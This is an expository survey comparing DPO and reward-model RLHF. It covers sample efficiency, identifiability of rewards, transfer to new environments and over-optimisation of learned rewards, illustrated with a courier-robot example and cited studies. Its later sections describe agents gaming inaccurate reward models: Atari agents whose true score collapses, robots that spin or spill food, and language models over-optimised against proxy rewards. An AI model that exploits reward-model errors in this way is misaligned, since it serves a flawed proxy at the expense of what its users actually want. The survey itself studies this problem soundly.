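Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two designs also need a good enough starting model. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected one 50%, a utility difference of 2 with β = 1 still leaves the rejected answer almost seven times as likely. By their own equations, the route through a reward model has the same weakness, because both losses are lowest when the utility difference is 2 and both routes then lead to the same bad policy. The example is a reason to improve the starting model or lower β, but it does not show that the optima differ.

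In practice the second condition is the hardest to meet, because comparisons are limited. A simple utility function can require a complicated policy. A reward model only has to score the finished answer, while a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. The probability it gives that token must therefore reflect how good the answers that start with it tend to be.

Shi and colleagues built a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the first token's reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of the learned utility falls in proportion to (k log d)/n for a suitable reward learner, but no faster than d/n for DPO once n is large. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The reward learner achieves this rate by searching for a function with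 few non-zero weights, which is hard to compute, and the guarantee for a more practical method is weaker.

### Use in 2026

DPO is the best-known direct method for language models. Yang and colleagues describe it as popular and widely adopted, but they give no figures on its use. Researchers also still use contrastive preference learning. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on it to learn safe policies from existing data.

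## Which design gets better behaviour from the same feedback?

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or a round of reinforcement learning. But the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so both designs handle users with circular preferences poorly.

The main reason to keep a reward model is still that it can score behaviour the user has never judged. However, it requires training a second model and adding a second stage of optimisation, and errors from the first stage carry over into the second.

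Fresh attempts can also be expensive. Training a language model agent to carry out long research tasks with reinforcement learning would need a constant supply of them. *OffSeeker* (2026) instead generates several attempts per task in advance, pairs the two best with the two worst, and trains the agent on about 21,000 such pairs with DPO.

### Language models trained on the same comparisons

Developers who use a reward model often train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts the final score from each half-written answer. PPO makes a token more likely if the answer scored higher than predicted, and limits how much one update can change the token's probability.

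Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used both PPO and DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

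In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a 13-billion-parameter model and five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both designs. The scores are averages over tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Comparisons from | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
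| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

This study also tested whether a reward model can use unlabelled prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and unlabelled school mathematics problems, PPO raised accuracy on similar problems from 46% to 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse using mathematics prompts than using UltraFeedback's own. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average with any of the reward models. So a reward model can extend the user's feedback to new prompts, but only if it scores responses to those prompts accurately.

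### Simulated robots

On simulated robot arms, contrastive preference learning mostly beat reward learning in the tests with computed preferences. But Hejna and colleagues gave both designs a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the reward learner lacked the main advantage of having a reward model, which is being able to try new behaviour and score it.

### Reward model, fresh answers or better data?

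PPO's lead on language models could come from the separate reward model, from training on fresh answers, or from better data. The first two are easy to confuse because a developer who adds a reward model usually starts training on fresh answers too.

The choice of data has the largest effect. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. That range is more than ten times PPO's average lead over DPO. The quality of the labels mattered more than the quality of the answers. Pairs written by strong, middling and weak models gave similar results. In a safety task, Xu and colleagues raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4% to 95.8% without a reward model. They first trained the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset, then removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. PPO reached 99.5% without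 these changes, and its answers were more helpful.

To isolate the effect of fresh answers, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss function for both designs: IPO, a relative of DPO's. The offline version trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, while the online version trained on new pairs generated by the current policy and labelled by a learned preference model. A larger preference model stood in for the user, both to label the original pairs and to evaluate the results. The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same distance from the starting model.

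The team then saved every pair from the online run. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online result, because each update is the same. But when the team shuffled them, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, even though the answers and labels were the same. Light shuffling did no harm. The policy therefore seems to benefit from seeing answers close to those it currently writes, and a wider variety of answers is not enough. High-quality answers didn't help much either. Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy produced a model only slightly better than the starting one.

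A test by Swamy and colleagues in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward model. The starting policy wrote pairs of summaries, and GPT-4o labelled them. DPO on these labels did about as well as DPO on fresh summaries from the same policy, labelled by a reward model. The reward model therefore added almost nothing while the summaries came from the starting policy. It helped in the next round, when training on its labels for the improved policy's summaries raised the win rate again without further judgements from GPT-4o.

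PPO can also outperform DPO without a learned utility function. In the programming tasks of Xu and colleagues, the reward came from running the code on test cases. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 44.4% of introductory problems within five attempts. Iterative DPO, whose labels came from the same tests, solved 34.2%, less than the starting model's 38.6%. These results show how well each algorithm uses a nearly perfect reward, but they are little evidence about the value of learning one.

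### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

Suppose the courier's user answers 100 questions, and a reward model fitted to the answers then labels a million pairs of trips. Those labels contain no information about the user beyond what was in the 100 answers. By the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Generating fresh trips adds no information about the user either. Swamy and colleagues had also proved that the two designs reach the same policy under ideal conditions, so they wanted to know why fitting a reward model first works better in practice.

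The first experiment was a controlled test on summaries of forum posts. Both designs used the same comparisons, starting model, network architecture (with one extra layer for the reward model) and DPO optimiser. For the reward-model design, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. This design's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever fraction of the comparisons was used.

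Their explanation is that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to write. Suppose a yard has ten gates, each with a short wet route and a long dry one, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. If the user's utility depends only on steps and wet tiles, each gate has a tipping point, the penalty per wet tile above which the dry route is better. If all ten tipping points differ, the best route changes from wet to dry at one gate at a time as the penalty rises from zero, so only 11 policies can be best. If the user also makes no mistakes, comparisons at four well-chosen gates are enough to find the right policy, while a learner that treats every gate separately needs comparisons at all ten.

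A neural network has no such limit built in, and in these experiments the reward model and the policy could represent equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. In their explanation, training on the comparisons produces a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning only has to find the best policy for it. They support this with the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as large ones.

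Both designs used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a difference in penalties could not explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh summaries barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that redundant examples make the optimisation easier.

If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish when writing a good answer is no harder than recognising one. The researchers tried two such tasks:

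- **Two-word summaries.** With almost no sequence to plan, the reward-model design gained at most about 1 percentage point.
- **Summaries scored by word overlap with a reference.** Anyone who knows the reference well enough to score a summary can simply copy it. Here the reward-model design gained nothing, although a second pass of ordinary DPO still improved the score slightly.

Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the original comparisons cover more of the possibilities and fresh answers add less. In the other task, the reward model never sees the reference, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. The experiment with GPT-4o's labels also fits the theory less well. If a simple reward function narrows the search, it should have helped in the first round too, but there it only matched the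 original labels.

Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. The explanation also doesn't show why shuffling the online pairs hurt so much in Tang and colleagues' experiments. A combination seems more likely, in which a reward model learns a rule that works on answers nobody has judged, and fresh answers help the policy act on that rule. The data processing inequality allows both, because it limits how much information the labels contain but does not guarantee that training uses all of it.

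### How many comparisons does each design need?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, worked out how the shortfall from the best policy depends on the number of comparisons, n. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, that the policy is a softmax over a weighted sum of d_P features, and that both designs find their exact optimum. Leaving out constants and the cost of staying near the starting model, the shortfalls are

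reward model: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn)

DPO's shortfall shrinks faster as the number of comparisons grows, so with equal numbers of features and a fixed β, it eventually becomes smaller than the reward-model route's. With 100 features each and β = 0.1, the shortfall at 1,000 comparisons is 0.32 for the reward-model route and 1 for DPO. At a million comparisons, it is 0.01 for the reward-model route and 0.001 for DPO.

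But a fixed β also keeps the policy close to the starting model, and the error this causes does not shrink with more data. The reward-model route can avoid this error by lowering β, but lowering β increases DPO's other error. DPO does best with β proportional to √(d_P/n), which makes its shortfall √(d_P/n). If the reward has 10 features and the policy has 1,000, DPO then needs 100 times as many comparisons to do as well as the reward-model route. Such a difference is most likely in tasks with many steps.

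The advantage can reverse if no weighted sum of the chosen features matches the user's utility. The reward-model approach then has an extra error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce its own error by lowering β as the data grows. These formulas describe linear models, so they are a guide to what matters in a neural network, but not to the size of the gap.

### When a model cannot represent the right answer

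Shi and colleagues extended this analysis beyond linear models. Assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, they compared the two designs by the user's true utility minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| | Reward model can represent the user's utility | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
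| **Policy network cannot** | Reward model is at least as good | Either can win |

In theory, fresh answers and a separate reward model can each help without the other. If only the policy network is too limited, DPO can do worse than the reward-model route even when users label fresh answers throughout training. If both networks are too limited in exactly the same way, ordinary DPO and the reward-model route tie, and DPO with freshly labelled answers can beat both.

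The team tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the user. Both designs trained on fresh answers. When the researchers froze half of the policy network and gave the reward-model design a perfect reward model, that design did better than DPO. When they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted, DPO did better. DPO also did better under both restrictions, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy. The tests are small, but they separate the effect of the reward model from that of fresh answers.

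It is hard to know which cell of the table a large language model belongs in. Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model, since each token's probability has to reflect everything that may follow. But developers often make the reward model much smaller than the policy. In one 2022 system, the policy had 175 billion parameters and the reward model had 6 billion.

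DPO has a further weakness when the comparisons leave out some behaviour. Suppose the courier starts out taking trip A half the time and trip B the other half, so it never drives into the drain. The user always prefers B to A. DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of these two trips, and reaches its minimum whenever A's probability is zero. A policy that takes B 10% of the time and drives into the drain 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. Xu and colleagues used a similar example to show that DPO's loss allows policies that the penalised reward-model route rules out. That route keeps a starting probability of zero at zero.

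In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unjudged answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it applied the penalty to answers the policy produced.

### Memory, computation and tuning

PPO with a reward model uses four networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. DPO uses only the first two. If each network has 13 billion parameters stored in 2 bytes apiece, PPO needs 104 gigabytes to hold them and DPO needs 52. Training a network takes more memory than storing it, and PPO trains two at once, the policy and the value model.

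PPO is also harder to tune than DPO. When Xu and colleagues used PPO with small batches on the introductory programming problems, the success rate fell from the starting model's 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the starting model used in the penalty raised it to 44.4%. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues mainly had to choose β and the step size. For PPO, they also had to adjust the penalty to the size of the reward model, and training sometimes collapsed when it ran for more than one pass over the prompts.

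For a 13-billion-parameter model and about 61,000 comparisons, training the reward model took about 10 hours, and the PPO run then took three days on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. DPO took 9 hours. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. In a separate timing test, generating answers in larger batches cut the PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but the policy then learned from slightly outdated answers and its average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data. The 60-hour run also scored half a point less than the 62.2 reported for the same setup in the main comparison, so small differences between single runs may be noise.

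## Which design carries over to new situations?

Most of those experiments tested agents on the kind of task they had trained for. Ng and Russell claimed that a reward function is also the most transferable definition of a task. Suppose the courier robot moves to a second building, where it can reach the door in 12 dry steps or in 5 steps with 1 wet tile. A robot that has learned the true weights, −1 per step and −3 per wet tile, scores the long route −12 and the short one −8, so it takes the short route. A robot that has copied the rule "take the dry route" from the yard takes the long one, which leaves the user 4 worse off.

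But the utility learner may not have the true weights. Suppose its only data is that the user prefers trip B to trip A in the yard, and it learns weights of 0 per step and −1 per wet tile. These weights score A at −2 and B at 0. The difference is 2, the same as with the true weights, so both sets of weights predict the user's answer equally well. In the second building, the wrong weights score the long route at 0 and the short one at −1, so the robot takes the long route, which is the same mistake the robot with the copied rule makes.

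Many other weights also fit the comparison, and the robot chooses correctly in the second building only if its penalty per step is more than 0.2. An ordinary learner whose weights both start at 0 does even worse than the one above. Each gradient update raises the step weight twice as much as it lowers the wet-tile weight, because B has 4 more steps and 2 fewer wet tiles. The learner reaches the right difference at +0.4 per step and −0.2 per wet tile, so the robot favors longer trips. Comparisons with trip C would not correct this, because avoiding a puddle takes two extra steps on all three trips.

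### Different rewards, same behaviour

This ambiguity has a general form called potential-based shaping. A potential function, Φ, gives every state a number, with 0 for states where the task ends. Shaping changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the potentials of a trip's intermediate states cancel, so the trip's return changes only by −Φ(first state). This change is the same for every trip from the gate, so the best trip stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

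If the robot can only roll forward along trips A and B, the wrong weights of 0 and −1 are a shaped version of the true ones. The potential is −8 at the gate and rises by 1 with each step onto a dry tile and by 3 with each step onto a wet one. It reaches 0 at the door on both trips, since A has two dry steps and two wet ones and B has eight dry ones. Shaping adds these increases to the true rewards of −1 for a dry tile and −4 for a wet one, which gives 0 and −1.

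In the second building, the same rises add up to 12 on the long route and 7 on the short one. A potential function must rise by the same amount on every route between the same two states, so the wrong weights describe a different task there. Shaping is harmless as long as the potentials stay attached to the same states, but the robot has applied the weights to new states.

### What feedback can identify

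Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown about the reward after unlimited feedback in one environment. The table leaves out steps that the agent can never take in that environment, and feedback gives no information about those steps.

| Feedback | What stays unknown about the reward |
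|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping, with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, with the same potential at every starting state |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of pieces of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of any length | The scale, and in some tasks everything except the order and the zero point |
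| Action values, Q(s, a) | How the reward depends on where an action happens to lead |

The fourth row requires more than most real feedback provides. The learner must know exactly how consistent the user is, and the comparisons must include clips of different lengths, even one step against no steps. If all clips are the same length, the learner can't detect a constant added to every reward.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays where it learned, because every reward function that fits the feedback has the same best policies there. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. In a new environment, reward functions that fit the old feedback can have different best policies, but feedback from several environments can narrow the possibilities. If the courier's user also chooses between the two routes in the second building, and picks the short one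 98% of the time, the utility difference there is about 4. Only the true weights fit both that difference and the difference of 2 in the yard.

### Why value transfers worse than reward

Unlike a reward-based utility function, a value-based one includes everything that would follow a step, and that depends on the building.

Suppose the robot has learned the value of every tile in the yard, and builders then put a barrier halfway along trip B. The first tile of trip B still scores −7 and the first tile of trip A −9, so the robot sets off along B. Four steps later it meets the barrier and rolls back one tile. The tile at the barrier still has the highest score within reach, so the robot rolls forward again, and repeats this until the user supplies new ratings. A robot that has instead learned the rewards and has an up-to-date map recalculates the values and takes trip C.

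Advantages fall in between. When each action has only one possible result, the advantage under the best policy is the true reward shaped with each state's value as the potential. A robot that plans again by adding up accurate advantages along each trip would score trip A at −2 and trip C at −1, and correctly take C. But a robot that takes the action with the highest advantage on each tile would head for the barrier.

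Planning again does not help if actions start to have different results. Suppose ice makes the robot slide onto a wet tile on 10% of its attempts at one step. The true rewards are −1 when it stays dry and −4 when it slides, an average of −1.3. A learned reward of −2 for staying dry and +5 for sliding has the same average, so it gives the same action values. If the ice spreads and the robot slides every time, the true reward is −4 but the learned reward is +5, so the robot goes out of its way to slide onto the wet tile.

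Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen to any extent. A reward function that fits the old action values perfectly can give any average reward to each action whose results have changed. The result holds only if the reward can vary with the state an action leads to. A reward that depends only on the starting state and the action avoids this problem, but it would still give −1.3 for the step even after the robot had begun to slide every time.

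The theorem applies to anything a learner could calculate from action values, including regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret are enough to find the best policy, but that guarantee covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons. Feedback that already takes the future into account is therefore convenient in the environment where the user gives it, but less informative in other environments.

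### Blocked paths in the grid world

Knox and Stone tested whether agents trained by live ratings had learned anything beyond a route. They used only the agents that had planned with VI-TAMER in their continuing grid world and had reached the goal five times within 300 moves.

Knox and Stone first started each agent from 10 cells that were not on the shortest path, some of which it might never have visited. An agent passed if it reached the goal within 100 moves. Agents with higher discount factors passed more often, and 18 of the 19 agents trained with γ = 0.99 passed from all 10 cells. Knox and Stone point out that agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice in those cells.

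Then they put an obstacle two cells from the goal, which blocked the shortest path but left a longer way round.

| Discount factor | Agents that still reached the goal within 100 moves |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

The poor result for γ = 1 is unsurprising, because returns in a task that never ends can then be infinite. Every agent's utility function predicted a rating for each move in each cell. With γ = 0, this function represents only the user's preferred moves, so the agent behaves much like one that has learned a policy. With γ = 0.99, the function can also make the goal itself attractive to the agent.

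Even then, 10 of the 19 agents failed. Ratings may describe only a route, whatever the discount factor. Some trainers said they had rewarded the moves they wanted and punished the rest, and a function fitted to such ratings contains no information about the goal. The test therefore supports the claim that a far-sighted agent can learn something transferable from ratings if the user happens to provide it, which is weaker than Ng and Russell's claim.

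### Reward models on unfamiliar text

For language models, researchers have compared separately trained, explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of policies trained with DPO on the same preference data. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three datasets at a time, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

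Other tests changed one thing at a time. Reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles, and models trained on one set of answers judged another language model's answers to the same kind of prompts. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both cases. The choice of reward also affected further training. Two more rounds of DPO on fresh answers raised a small model's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.09% to 13.86% when the explicit model labelled the answers, but only to 11.13% when the implicit reward did.

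Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of those answers. Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

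They argue that an explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. Raising one answer's score therefore also raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit reward, by contrast, is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens.

Suppose a model answers "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope" with 25% probability each, and is then trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" might rise to 78% and that of "No" fall to 1%. "Sure" and "Nope" would each drop to about 10.5%, because the four probabilities must add up to 100%. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are both −0.87, so the model has learned nothing about which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues proved that this always happens with one-token answers if training leaves the internal representations unchanged. With longer answers,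 training can even give a paraphrase of the good answer a lower reward than a paraphrase of the bad one.

They then tested six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
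| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit model transferred better when the wording changed, but the implicit one did as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the second result to future work. That result need not contradict the earlier study, which covered chat, instructions and summaries but not code or reasoning. When trained on mathematics, both kinds of model performed close to chance on chat and code.

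The study also tested the idea that reward models do better because a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Finding one is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit model on 98.0%, yet the policy used to compute the implicit reward never produced a correct cycle.

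An implicit reward can rank a correct answer above wrong ones even if the policy would almost never write it, because the reward depends only on how much training changes each answer's probability. With β = 1, a correct answer can score 1 point above the wrong ones if its probability rises from one in a billion to less than three in a billion. So the difficulty of writing good answers does not explain why implicit rewards rank unfamiliar answers poorly, though it could still explain why policies trained with DPO write worse answers.

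### Robots and unseen tasks

A robot's user may have only a few objects to demonstrate with. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who packs a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn to pack paintbrushes when the user meant art supplies, just as the courier may learn to avoid puddles at any cost.

Their method gives a language model the user's demonstrations along with other behaviour in the same scenes, and asks what the user was trying to do. When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it plays the same role as one from training. If so, the old reward function scores the new object like the familiar one, for example modelling clay like a paintbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by name. Matching by appearance can confuse a paintbrush with a dish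 scrubber, and matching by name can confuse it with a toothbrush. The language model supplies the information missing from the demonstrations, so a wrong guess would mislead the robot, for example into taking the clay off the table when the user meant only painting supplies.

Other researchers train one reward model on many robots, hoping it will work on new ones. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as general reward functions for robots and trained its own. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model takes a video and an instruction and predicts how far the task has progressed. It was also trained to predict which of two videos shows the task done better.

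Robometer was tested on 976 new recordings from three institutions, including three kinds of robot that were missing from the training data. It had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, with 1 as a perfect score and 0 as no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and the better of two RoboReward models scored 0.50. When trained on progress alone, Robometer scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

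Failures matter because progress and elapsed time rise together in a recording of a smooth success, so a model can score well just by tracking elapsed time. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that tests with only successful recordings cannot detect this.

Robometer's scores were also good enough to train a policy on. An existing policy for a robot arm succeeded at a task 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards, and no further training of the reward model, the policy succeeded 85% of the time. With RoboReward it reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the policy improved from 20% to 70% with Robometer and not at all with RoboReward.

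Some learned rewards fail in new situations. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward model gave meaningless scores in a simulated scene it had not been trained on. Rewards from a world model, a network trained on large amounts of data to predict what happens next, still worked, and only the policy trained with them completed the task in the new scene.

Robometer comes closest to Ng and Russell's idea of a reward function that carries over to new tasks. Liang and colleagues used one reward function to improve a robot's performance on tasks for which nobody had rated its attempts. But they did not train a policy on the same million recordings, so a policy might have carried over just as well.

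## What happens when an agent optimises an inaccurate utility function?

An agent can choose an overrated action even when its learned utility function, such as Robometer, scores most behaviour accurately. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and a score can be high because the action is good or because the function overrates it. The harder the agent searches, the more likely it is to find an overrated action.

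### Right on 99% of the data

Suppose the user has scored 1,000 of the courier's trips. The robot took trips A, B and C 330 times each. On the other 10 trips it took a dry shortcut of 3 steps across the user's flower bed, which the user scored at −50. The utility function has weights for steps and wet tiles, but no input for flowers. With weights of −1 per step and −3 per wet tile, it scores trips A, B and C exactly right and the shortcut at −3. A learner that minimises the average size of the errors keeps these weights, because changing them to fit 10 trips would make the scores for the other 990 less accurate.

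The function's average error on the training data is only 0.47, and it ranks about 2% of random pairs of trips in the wrong order. But the robot takes the shortcut every time, because the shortcut's score of −3 is the highest, and each delivery leaves the user 42 worse off than trip B would. The average error on the trips the robot takes is now 47, because they are all shortcuts, which were only 1% of the training data.

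### When does a low training error guarantee good behaviour?

The agent's regret is the true utility of the best option minus that of the option it chose. The agent prefers the wrong option only if the errors in the two scores cover this gap, so

regret ≤ error on the best option + error on the chosen option

Let ε be the average error on the training data, and suppose that every option makes up at least a share p of that data. The two errors then add up to at most ε/p, which gives

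regret ≤ ε / p

For the courier, the limit is 0.47 / 0.01 = 47, and the actual regret is 42. If the data cover every option, a designer can therefore make the regret as small as they like by making the error small enough.

A designer who settles on an acceptable error first has no such guarantee. If an option is worse than the best one by L and makes up a share q of the data, overrating it by slightly more than L makes the agent choose it but adds only about q × L to the average error. If one trip in 100,000 used the shortcut, an average error of 0.00042 would be enough to send the robot through the flowers every time. If no trip used it, the robot could still do this with a training error of zero. Scoring more trips in the same proportions would not help, because q would stay the same.

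In tasks with many steps, the errors add up. In language models, p is extremely small because no dataset can cover every possible answer.

Staying close to the starting policy limits the damage. Suppose the robot initially takes the shortcut 1% of the time and each of the other trips 33% of the time. Best-of-n sampling picks the shortcut whenever it is among the samples, which happens 4% of the time with 4 samples and 63% with 100. With penalised training, the robot takes the shortcut 75% of the time if β is 1 and 3% if β is 5. But with β at 5, it takes trip B, the best one, only 39% of the time.

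### Frozen reward models in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used demonstrations and comparisons of short clips to train agents to play nine games. A program with access to the game score made most of the comparisons. The agent and the reward model were trained together, and the reward model kept receiving new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour.

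The team then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better on any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour whose reward the model overestimated. In the original runs, new comparisons had corrected such errors soon after the agent began to exploit them.

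### Causal confusion

A reward model can pass a test on new data and still produce poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, all computed from the true reward. They then compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one.

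| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions scored the failing agents higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward models rather than in reinforcement learning. The models showed causal confusion, meaning that they relied on features that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. In the reaching task, fast arm movements correlated weakly with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. A spoon behind the patient's head therefore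 scored better than one at the mouth.

Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help with feeding, where the task required the misleading input. Errors in the preferences made the confusion worse without lowering test accuracy much. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

Missing inputs were most harmful in the feeding task. When the reward model's inputs left out what happened to the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the utility function needed the missing information but the policy did not.

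### How far can an agent optimise before things get worse?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a language model is optimised for a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the user. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's gold score.

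Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. This β is not the penalty in the training objective. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, the gain drops to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

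Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in the curves mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They draw this conclusion because random noise in the scores cannot explain the downturn. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and independent, normally distributed noise adds a variance of 1, an answer that scores 5 above average is, on average, truly 4 above average. The improvement is smaller than the score indicates, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

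Their experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they leave out errors in human judgement. People sometimes prefer behaviour that only looks right, such as a robot hand that appears to grasp a ball but doesn't.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

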